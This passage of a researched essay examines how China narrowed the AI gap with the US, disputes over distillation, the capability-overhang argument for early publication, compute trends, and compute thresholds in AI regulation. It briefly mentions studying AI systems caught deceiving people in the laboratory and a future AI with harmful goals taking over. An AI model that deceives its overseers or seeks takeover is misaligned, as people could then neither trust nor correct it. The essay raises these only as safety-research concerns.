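Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These figures show the gap narrowing but cannot be converted into months. When every good model scores above 90 per cent on a test, a difference of a few points may mean a long lag or none at all.

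### What the first large Chinese models borrowed

The earliest evidence that papers mattered comes from the year after GPT-3, when Chinese groups began to build models of a similar size. In April 2021, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described one with about 200 billion parameters. The group chose its basic design after reading about GPT-3 and running some experiments of their own. They also followed a method for cleaning web text that OpenAI had explained in an appendix to the GPT-3 paper. They trained a small program to score each document's quality and deleted the worst ones. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, and its paid service was restricted and mostly useful in English, so the paper was the best guide the group had.

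Much of the group's work was on problems the paper could not help with. The largest open collections of Chinese text were too small, so the group made its own by reducing 80 terabytes of raw material to 1.1 terabytes of usable text. It trained on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend chips, so it had to write software that divided the calculation in five ways at once. The group also added a layer to help the network predict the next token.

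PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers ran their broad set of language tests only on two much smaller versions. It appeared a month before South Korea's HyperCLOVA, the first model to meet Ben Cottier's compute threshold for a GPT-3-like model.

Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in June 2021, drew on Google's research. It had 1.75 trillion parameters and was a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. In January 2021, Google researchers had described such a model with more than a trillion parameters. Google's software depended on its own chips, so Chinese researchers wrote a version for ordinary graphics chips.

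### What DeepSeek took from the scaling laws

DeepSeek's scaling study of January 2024 drew on the Western scaling laws directly. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that has grown since it first appeared, summarises the experiments. DeepSeek took eight compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and, for each, tried ten ways of dividing the budget between the model and the data. This is essentially the fixed-compute method that DeepMind had published in 2022. The results were:

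M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243

D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757

C is the compute budget and D is the number of tokens. The survey calls M the model size, but M multiplied by D equals C, so M must be the number of operations per token. Dividing M by six gives roughly the number of parameters. For a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the formulas give just under one billion parameters and 21 billion tokens, almost exactly matching DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI's 2020 exponents of 0.73 and 0.27 would have given DeepSeek badly wrong recommendations at larger budgets.

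DeepSeek also worked out how to choose two important settings as budgets grow. These are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text that the program processes between adjustments to the parameters:

batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

learning rate = 0.3118 × C^−0.1250

A developer with ten times as much compute should roughly double the batch size and lower the learning rate by a quarter. This was a useful addition because untuned settings were among the faults that had distorted OpenAI's scaling law, as Porian's group showed later that year.

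The published laws probably helped DeepSeek less than the resemblance suggests. Even if all 80 runs had used the largest budget, they would have taken 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Any company that could afford to train a large model could also afford to measure the law itself, and DeepSeek did so even though DeepMind's answer was public. DeepSeek learned from the papers that such a law existed and got a tested method for measuring it. Without them, it would have made some false starts, which would more likely have taken months than years.

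DeepSeek's later success was also consistent with these laws. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, became famous for its low cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that V3 needed about 2.5 million hours of chip time, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported. The estimate covers only how much computation the model needed, so it doesn't explain why V3 performed so well for that amount.

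### Talent, chips and downloaded weights

Recent explanations of China's progress seldom start with papers. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, made up of domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning employees. Published papers are on neither list. That may be because American companies now publish so little of value, or because everyone has the old papers and they no longer give any competitor an advantage.

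Talent is the hardest of these to separate from papers, because a skilled team gets more out of a paper and good papers reduce the need to hire people from leading labs. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had trained and worked only in China. This counts against the idea that China simply imported its expertise from American laboratories. It also makes papers look more important, since people who have never worked at OpenAI or Google have to learn those companies' methods from what they publish.

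Chinese developers have mostly been at a disadvantage in chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese models have used far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 139. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, took about eight times as much and scored 142. GPT-4, released two years before R1, took five times as much compute as R1 and scored 126. Chinese developers must therefore have caught up with GPT-4 through better methods or better data rather than more hardware. Those methods or data could have come from papers, their own research or American models.

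Western weights helped newcomers most in 2023, after Meta's LLaMA leaked. That November, programmers noticed that Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, used LLaMA's design with two components renamed. 01.AI had copied the design but trained its own weights. By 2025 the leading Chinese developers had little left to gain from open Western models. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that April, scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, six points below DeepSeek's R1, released three months earlier.

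### The dispute over distillation

American officials now say China narrowed the gap mostly through distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got round regional bans through proxy services called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it had greatly shortened their development times.

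DeepSeek's recipe for R1 included about 800,000 selected answers, which would come to four billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 tokens each. Output from American models on that scale could fill an entire post-training dataset, but it would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used to pre-train leading models. A company would still need a strong model of its own to train on the answers.

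The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before several of the listed models existed. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give. These models could have helped to train only later versions, such as V3.2, released in December 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to help train the originals. OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 matched, is not on the list. The timing is more plausible for the charge against Moonshot, which the agencies say used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

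Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other records for a November 2026 report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was appealing because a team could pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

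A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

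China's public response to the advisory was sharper. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and pointed out that American companies distil models too. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had not read the reports, and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

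Distillation is generally legal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. How much of the gap it closed matters more here than whether it is theft, and the American case on that point is weaker than its wording suggests. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, months before the earliest date the agencies give for the distillation campaigns, though smaller-scale copying may have begun sooner. Distillation probably helped Chinese companies keep up with reasoning models and coding agents after that, but it doesn't explain well how they built models good enough to benefit from it.

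### What Western developers took from China

The transformer itself uses a technique developed in China. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published this technique in 2015, and Google's researchers adopted it two years later.

DeepSeek has since become one of the most useful sources of published methods. In 2025, the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. DeepSeek-V2 introduced a way to compress the keys and values that a transformer stores for every earlier token while it writes. Together with other changes, this let the 2024 model produce text 5.76 times as fast as DeepSeek's previous one. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on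 each other's models* that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models while American laboratories complained about distillation.

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google knows how much those companies have taken from Chinese papers, because they no longer describe their methods in detail. But they have good reason to read the papers. If a follower publishes something the leader lacks, the leader can use it to move further ahead, as North did in the invented case of the engineering exam. Chinese openness may therefore have made the gap wider than it would otherwise have been, and led to the most capable models arriving slightly sooner.

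### Whether secrecy widened the gap

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. Google had announced its own restrictions a month earlier. If Chinese companies had depended on a steady supply of new Western papers, they should have fallen further behind from about that time. The record does not show this:

| American model | What its developer disclosed | Chinese model that caught up | Lag |
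|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Design, settings and results | Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | 17 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results, almost nothing on method | The first to pass it on Epoch AI's index, May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1, September 2024 | General approach and two charts | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Test results, little on method | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

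The longest lag followed the most open publication, but the rows do not measure quite the same thing. Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, matched GPT-3 in size and training compute but may not have been as good. The other three rows compare test results, and the tests differ. Interest also changed, since few Chinese executives wanted a giant language model in 2020 and nearly all of them did after ChatGPT.

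The timing allows only a weak inference, because too much happened at once. American chip controls began in October 2022, ChatGPT came out in November, Google and OpenAI became more secretive in February and March 2023, and LLaMA's weights leaked in between. Chip controls and secrecy should both have widened the gap, while the enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT and the leaked weights should have narrowed it. Epoch AI's series starts in January 2023, so there is no earlier period to compare. Secrecy may have slowed Chinese companies even if these figures don't show it, since they might otherwise have caught up completely.

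Secrecy may also have changed the method Chinese companies used to follow American ones without changing the size of the gap. A developer that cannot read how a model works can still train its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. For tilmanr and Schaeffer, the method matters more than how many months the gap is, because they want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies deliberately slowed down. A rival that relies on distillation would slow down too, since it would have no better model to copy, but a rival with its own methods and chips would keep going.

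The record therefore suggests that China did not need each new Western paper to keep up. It may still have benefited greatly from the papers published from 2017 to 2022. Chinese researchers had already read those papers by the time American companies stopped publishing, so later secrecy could not undo what they had learned.

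## The argument that early publication prevents sudden jumps

Some safety researchers think that even if publication made capable AI arrive sooner, the world may be safer for it, because progress that people hold back now can come later all at once. Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly in this way, and OpenAI used a similar argument to defend moving quickly. The argument's strength depends on how much of a delay remains once developers catch up, and on how people use the extra time.

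### Two kinds of overhang

A compute overhang consists of chips and money that developers could put into larger models but haven't. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a September 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, suggests measuring it in factors of ten. A lab with an overhang of two could quickly train a model with 100 times as much compute as it used for its last one.

A capability overhang is a set of abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. GPT-3, for example, could do better at arithmetic by writing out its steps, but most researchers overlooked this for more than a year.

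Companies could use the scaling laws to predict what they would gain from more chips, which encouraged them to use up a compute overhang. Papers on prompting and RLHF helped developers get more out of models they had already trained. An overhang in what existing models can do can disappear much faster than a compute overhang. A new prompt can spread in a day, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

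### Why holding back might be dangerous

Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He would rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers who are already spending heavily have less room to scale up suddenly. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, for instance by catching them deceiving people in the laboratory. If so, an extra year near the end would help safety work more than an extra year at the beginning.

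He thinks the world would have been safer if humanity had somehow trained GPT-4 for $250 million in 2012, using more researchers and a larger number of slower chips. In his view, scaling up further would have been prohibitively difficult, and AI would already have been using much more of the world's hardware, leaving less for a sudden increase in AI systems. Spare hardware matters because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but runs on about eight. On those figures, the chips for one training run could run more than 1,000 copies.

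Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher whom Conjecture quotes, gave a related reason for doubting that anyone should actively slow AI down. He argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, which would make it easier for a future AI with harmful goals to take over.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a gradual transition to human-level AI was better than a sudden one because it would give people and governments time to adapt. Altman wrote, in a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that many at OpenAI favoured "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman thought that starting early would leave a smaller compute overhang and make it easier for developers to coordinate.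 A slow takeoff that began later would be safer still, but people who hold this view think that waiting makes one less likely.

Later in 2023 Christiano roughly estimated this tradeoff for agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in steps. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day with very powerful systems is worth about two days now. With these guesses the loss and the gain are equal, so he was unsure whether the acceleration was good or bad, and he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way of improving safety.

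### A worked example

Suppose that developers increase training compute fourfold every year, and that AI becomes dangerous at 64 times the starting level of compute. In the last three columns of the table, developers hold compute constant for two years, and then growth resumes at a different rate in each column.

| | No delay, 4× a year | Delay, then 16× a year | Delay, then 8× a year | Delay, then 4× a year |
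|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Year 4 | 256 | 256 | 64 | 16 |
| Compute reaches 64 after | 3 years | 3.5 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| Time spent between 16 and 64 | 12 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |

With the fastest catch-up, a two-year standstill delays the danger by only six months. Compute also grows 16-fold each year instead of fourfold, so researchers have half as long to study models just below the threshold. If growth resumes at its old rate, the delay remains two years and researchers keep all of that valuable study time.

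Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much more valuable the last stretch is. If a year between 16 and 64 is worth w ordinary years, the time before the threshold is worth:

- **No delay:** 2 + w
- **Delay, then 16× a year:** 3 + w/2
- **Delay, then 8× a year:** 3⅓ + 2w/3
- **Delay, then 4× a year:** 4 + w

With the fastest catch-up, the delay is harmful only if w exceeds 2. With catch-up at eight times a year, it is harmful only if w exceeds 4, and at four times a year it always helps. Christiano guesses that w is 2, in which case the delay makes no difference with the fastest catch-up and helps with any slower one.

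This result is less favourable to early progress than his calculation. The eightfold path matches his guess that half of the time is regained, since one year of the two-year delay disappears. But only four months of that year fall in the last stretch, whereas he valued all the regained time at the higher rate. The result also depends on where the last stretch begins, which is an arbitrary choice here.

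AI Impacts expects catch-up to fall between the two extremes. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a laboratory that had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. Successful models also bring in revenue, investors and researchers, and can help with research. A field that paused would miss these benefits, so it probably could not catch up fully.

Stein-Perlman adds that overhang clearly does not apply to slowing the spread of ideas, which would mean the argument fails for most withheld papers. That seems right if an idea leaks to one laboratory after another, but too strong if a finished product reveals it to everyone at once, because the other laboratories will have been buying chips in the meantime.

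### Objections and replies

Conjecture argues that no one can remove a capability overhang without advancing AI, because finding out what a model can do is itself a discovery. Once a technique is public, developers build it into later models from the start. Conjecture adds that there is no theory for determining which abilities are safe in which model, and an ability that is harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in GPT-4. It considers the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting a useful delay.

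Christiano interprets the same history differently. He points out that several people found the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and says that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. In his view, it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. If he is right, wider publicity in 2020 would not have helped the field much.

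The episode partly supports each side. The technique more than tripled PaLM's score on school maths problems without further training, which is the kind of jump Christiano was worried about. But OpenAI announced its first reasoning model more than two years later, so the jump on a test did not lead to an equally sudden change in products. There is also little sign that anyone used the earlier delay to prepare, and most safety researchers could hardly have done so because they didn't know about the technique.

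Conjecture also objects that early gains compound. The feedback that Stein-Perlman describes is one way they could, so it makes early publication more harmful as well as making it hard to catch up after a delay.

Christiano replied that extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns, because companies eager to scale up were already running short of chips and trained researchers. He thought governments and the wider public had more to learn from accurate information about AI's abilities than the people building it did.

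But he noted a limit to his argument. If every kind of progress happened a day sooner, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day sooner, so the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress. He thinks that software improvements give some time back, and that more and better chips do the opposite. The argument is therefore a better defence of papers on prompting than of anything that persuades companies to expand chip production. In 2020 the scaling laws encouraged developers to use chips that already existed, but the same reasoning later helped to justify buying far more.

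Some critics also doubt that companies would make good use of smoother progress. A commenter in the thread about Altman's statement accepted that an early start might make coordination easier, but only if companies were really trying to coordinate. They thought releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer and made coordination harder, and suspected that Altman was rationalising what he already wanted to do.

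Someone can also agree that time late in AI development is more valuable without wanting to speed up the early years. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a forum post, proposes aiming a slowdown at the range of AI abilities where safety work does the most good, and adjusting it as evidence comes in. This would lengthen the late period without shortening the early one, but somebody would need the power to impose it.

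Another risk is that the early burst of progress could continue all the way to dangerous AI, a possibility one forum user raised in 2020 about OpenAI's scaling. If the threshold in the example were 16 instead of 64, developers would reach it in year two without a delay and in year three with the fastest catch-up. Half of the delay would then remain, instead of a quarter. Smoothing works best when dangerous AI is still far enough away that the extra growth runs out before reaching it.

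### Whether spending jumped after ChatGPT

If overhangs disappear abruptly, there should have been a jump when people realised they had underestimated language models. In the summer of 2020, one forum writer predicted such a jump, with GPT-3 setting off projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later he called his post "shrill" and admitted that convincing people with large budgets was much harder than he had thought. Google's PaLM, announced almost two years after GPT-3, used about eight times as much compute, less than the roughly 14 times that fourfold annual growth would have produced.

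Spending did jump after ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew by about 70 per cent a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that later rate, the growth seen in 2023 would have taken about two years.

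The companies that run the largest data centres kept spending more. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had risen 70 per cent a year since March 2023, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. At that rate it would reach $770 billion in 2026, and in June 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported that spending was in line with that projection. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* found that spending had risen almost 180 per cent over the three years to the third quarter of 2025, or about 41 per cent a year.

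The largest training runs show no such jump. In Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, researchers started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and calculated how much compute later models would have used if growth had been steady. The last row of the table extends their calculation to Grok 4, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Predicted FLOP at 4× a year | Predicted FLOP at 5× a year | Estimated FLOP |
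|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could have affected only the later two models. Both fall between the two trend lines. When Epoch AI allowed for one sudden break in the trend for notable language models, the best-fitting date was November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. But plausible dates ranged from 2018 to 2023, and steady growth without a break fit the data better. AI supercomputers also grew steadily. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that their performance doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost doubled every year.

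The clearest changes in the growth of training compute were slowdowns. Growth among the ten largest models across all types slowed around 2018, to about fourfold a year. Among the largest language models, it slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers had been using up a compute overhang before 2018. Their experiments had been small for the hardware available, but going beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips. If so, this was a case of fast growth that ended when the overhang ran out.

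The record supports slow catch-up more than fast catch-up. After ChatGPT, investment rose quickly, but factories and data centres took time to turn it into larger models, and companies needed many of the new chips to serve users. The steady trend doesn't prove that ChatGPT had no effect on training. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and ChatGPT may have sustained that growth without speeding it up, since companies might have stopped paying for such increases if no product had shown that people wanted the results.

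A change in method had a more visible effect. Since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models that don't reason in this way. This fits Christiano's worry about abrupt change better than the compute trend does, because developers got much of the gain by training existing models differently. Even so, progress sped up over many months rather than overnight.

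Some compute overhang remains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half together. OpenAI could therefore increase its compute at most sevenfold to tenfold by taking over everyone else's chips, which would take about a year and a half at fourfold growth a year. The leaders are already using up this overhang. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

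If the two companies began with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which leaves much less room for a sudden surge than in 2020, and so less to gain from using up the overhang early. Christiano had already changed his assessment by 2023. He still thought faster progress in the previous decade would have reduced the danger, but he expected further acceleration to increase it.

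## What public scaling laws gave to safety work and regulation

Christiano thought that governments and the public had more to learn from accurate information about AI than its developers did. The scaling laws are a good test of that idea. Legislators in Europe and the United States wrote rules that depend on how much compute a developer uses, and AI companies used expected scale to decide when to test new models for dangerous abilities. But few of these uses required the scaling laws to be published as early as 2020, and there is little sign so far that the rules have changed how companies train models.

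### What outsiders could work out

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on can estimate its training compute, and from that its approximate loss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this predictability also helped governments, because they could track scarce chips and energy to the few companies able to train the largest models, estimate roughly how big the next advance would be, and prepare for it.

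Outsiders could also estimate when developers would run out of new text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. DeepMind's rule increases parameters and text at the same rate, so using 20 times as much text requires 400 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers reach that limit in a little over four years. This estimate is rough, and companies can reuse text or generate more, but people outside the laboratories can check the reasoning.

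### How compute became a legal trigger

Regulators have to decide which models to examine for danger, preferably before those models exist. Nobody can test the abilities of an untrained model, but the company planning it knows how much compute it intends to use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds because they can prompt an audit before training starts and they burden only the few companies that can afford such large training runs, once or twice a year each.

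| Measure | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk"; its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a report on each new model, and a safety framework if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |

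The EU's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The American order set a second threshold, for data centres that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a data centre would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California's law still uses the 10²⁶ figure. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

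A developer can check its position using the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose it plans to train on 15 trillion tokens:

- With 70 billion parameters, the run takes 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.
- With 400 billion parameters, it takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.
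- With 1.2 trillion parameters, it takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both.

California's compute threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to the state definition quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold, although neither stage would have done so alone.

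The rule of six comes from counting the calculations in a network, so legislators could have written these thresholds without knowing the exponents in any scaling law. They did need the more general finding that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number.

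### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the most impressive public demonstration of predicting a model's results before training it. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code very accurately.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and this formula, in which the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work:

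average of −log(pass rate) = α / Cᵏ

C is compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. In an invented example, a small model passes each problem 10 per cent of the time, which makes the left-hand side 2.3, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts this figure by 40 per cent. After three tenfold increases it is 0.5, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 61 per cent. A weak model's results can thus help predict the performance of a model that is good enough to sell.

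OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also described a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had become worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Publishing the scaling laws contributed little to OpenAI's forecast of some of GPT-4's abilities, since OpenAI had discovered the laws and could have used them in private. Outsiders could not repeat the forecast because OpenAI gave the compute of its small models only as fractions of GPT-4's. The GPT-4 technical report showed governments that a company could predict some of a model's abilities, but it gave them no advance notice because OpenAI published it seven months after GPT-4 had finished training.

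### Timing safety tests by scale

AI companies also used scale to schedule safety tests. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from further training. In its first framework, that December, OpenAI said it would test at every doubling. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

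Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, and one way to make the adjustment is with a scaling curve. If a new model reaches the loss that the old curve predicts for three times its compute, the company can count its compute as three times as large. If effective compute grows 16-fold from the last model tested, a company that tests at every doubling would test four times, one that tests at every fourfold increase would test twice, and one that tests at every sixfold increase would test once.

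The companies could have made these testing schedules from their own unpublished curves. Publication mainly let outsiders judge whether the intervals between tests were short enough. Companies have to keep stopping to test partly because a forecast of loss reveals little about danger, such as whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

### What compute fails to measure

Hooker mainly objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Regulators who set thresholds assume they know roughly which abilities appear at which scale, but she finds that researchers have a poor record of predicting this. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, grow with scale, but they already occur in models far below the thresholds. When she wrote in July 2024, no model in public use met the American threshold.

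She also shows that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates her case, because the thresholds measure compute rather than parameters. Falcon has more than 20 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute to train, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Still, a fivefold difference can put the weaker model above a threshold and the stronger one below it.

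The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute is above a threshold. GPT-4 is above it, but DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index with about a fifth of the compute, is below it.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time in two opposite ways. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 4 × 10²³ three years later. Budgets also grow, so the threshold catches more models that are ordinary by current standards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the growth in the compute of leading models at a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

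David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the second complaint in November 2026 about a proposed American safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold was about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models and could burden smaller developers. Sacks and Hooker could both be right, because a threshold can cover more than the leading companies and still miss some dangerous models.

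Reasoning models create a different problem for regulators. In early 2025, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs and were getting better results from reasoning. Caputo warned at the time that if pre-training stopped being the main source of progress, more companies would reach the frontier by more varied methods, and regulators could no longer find them by tracking the largest training runs. Developers have since kept increasing training compute, as Sacks's figure of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP suggests. But Caputo was right that reasoning would become a major source of progress, and DeepSeek showed that a company with a strong model could add it cheaply.

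California's definition of training includes reinforcement learning but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for 10,000 tokens instead of 100, it uses 100 times as much compute on the question and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its official training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none imposed any duty based on this use of compute.

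### How defenders of thresholds reply

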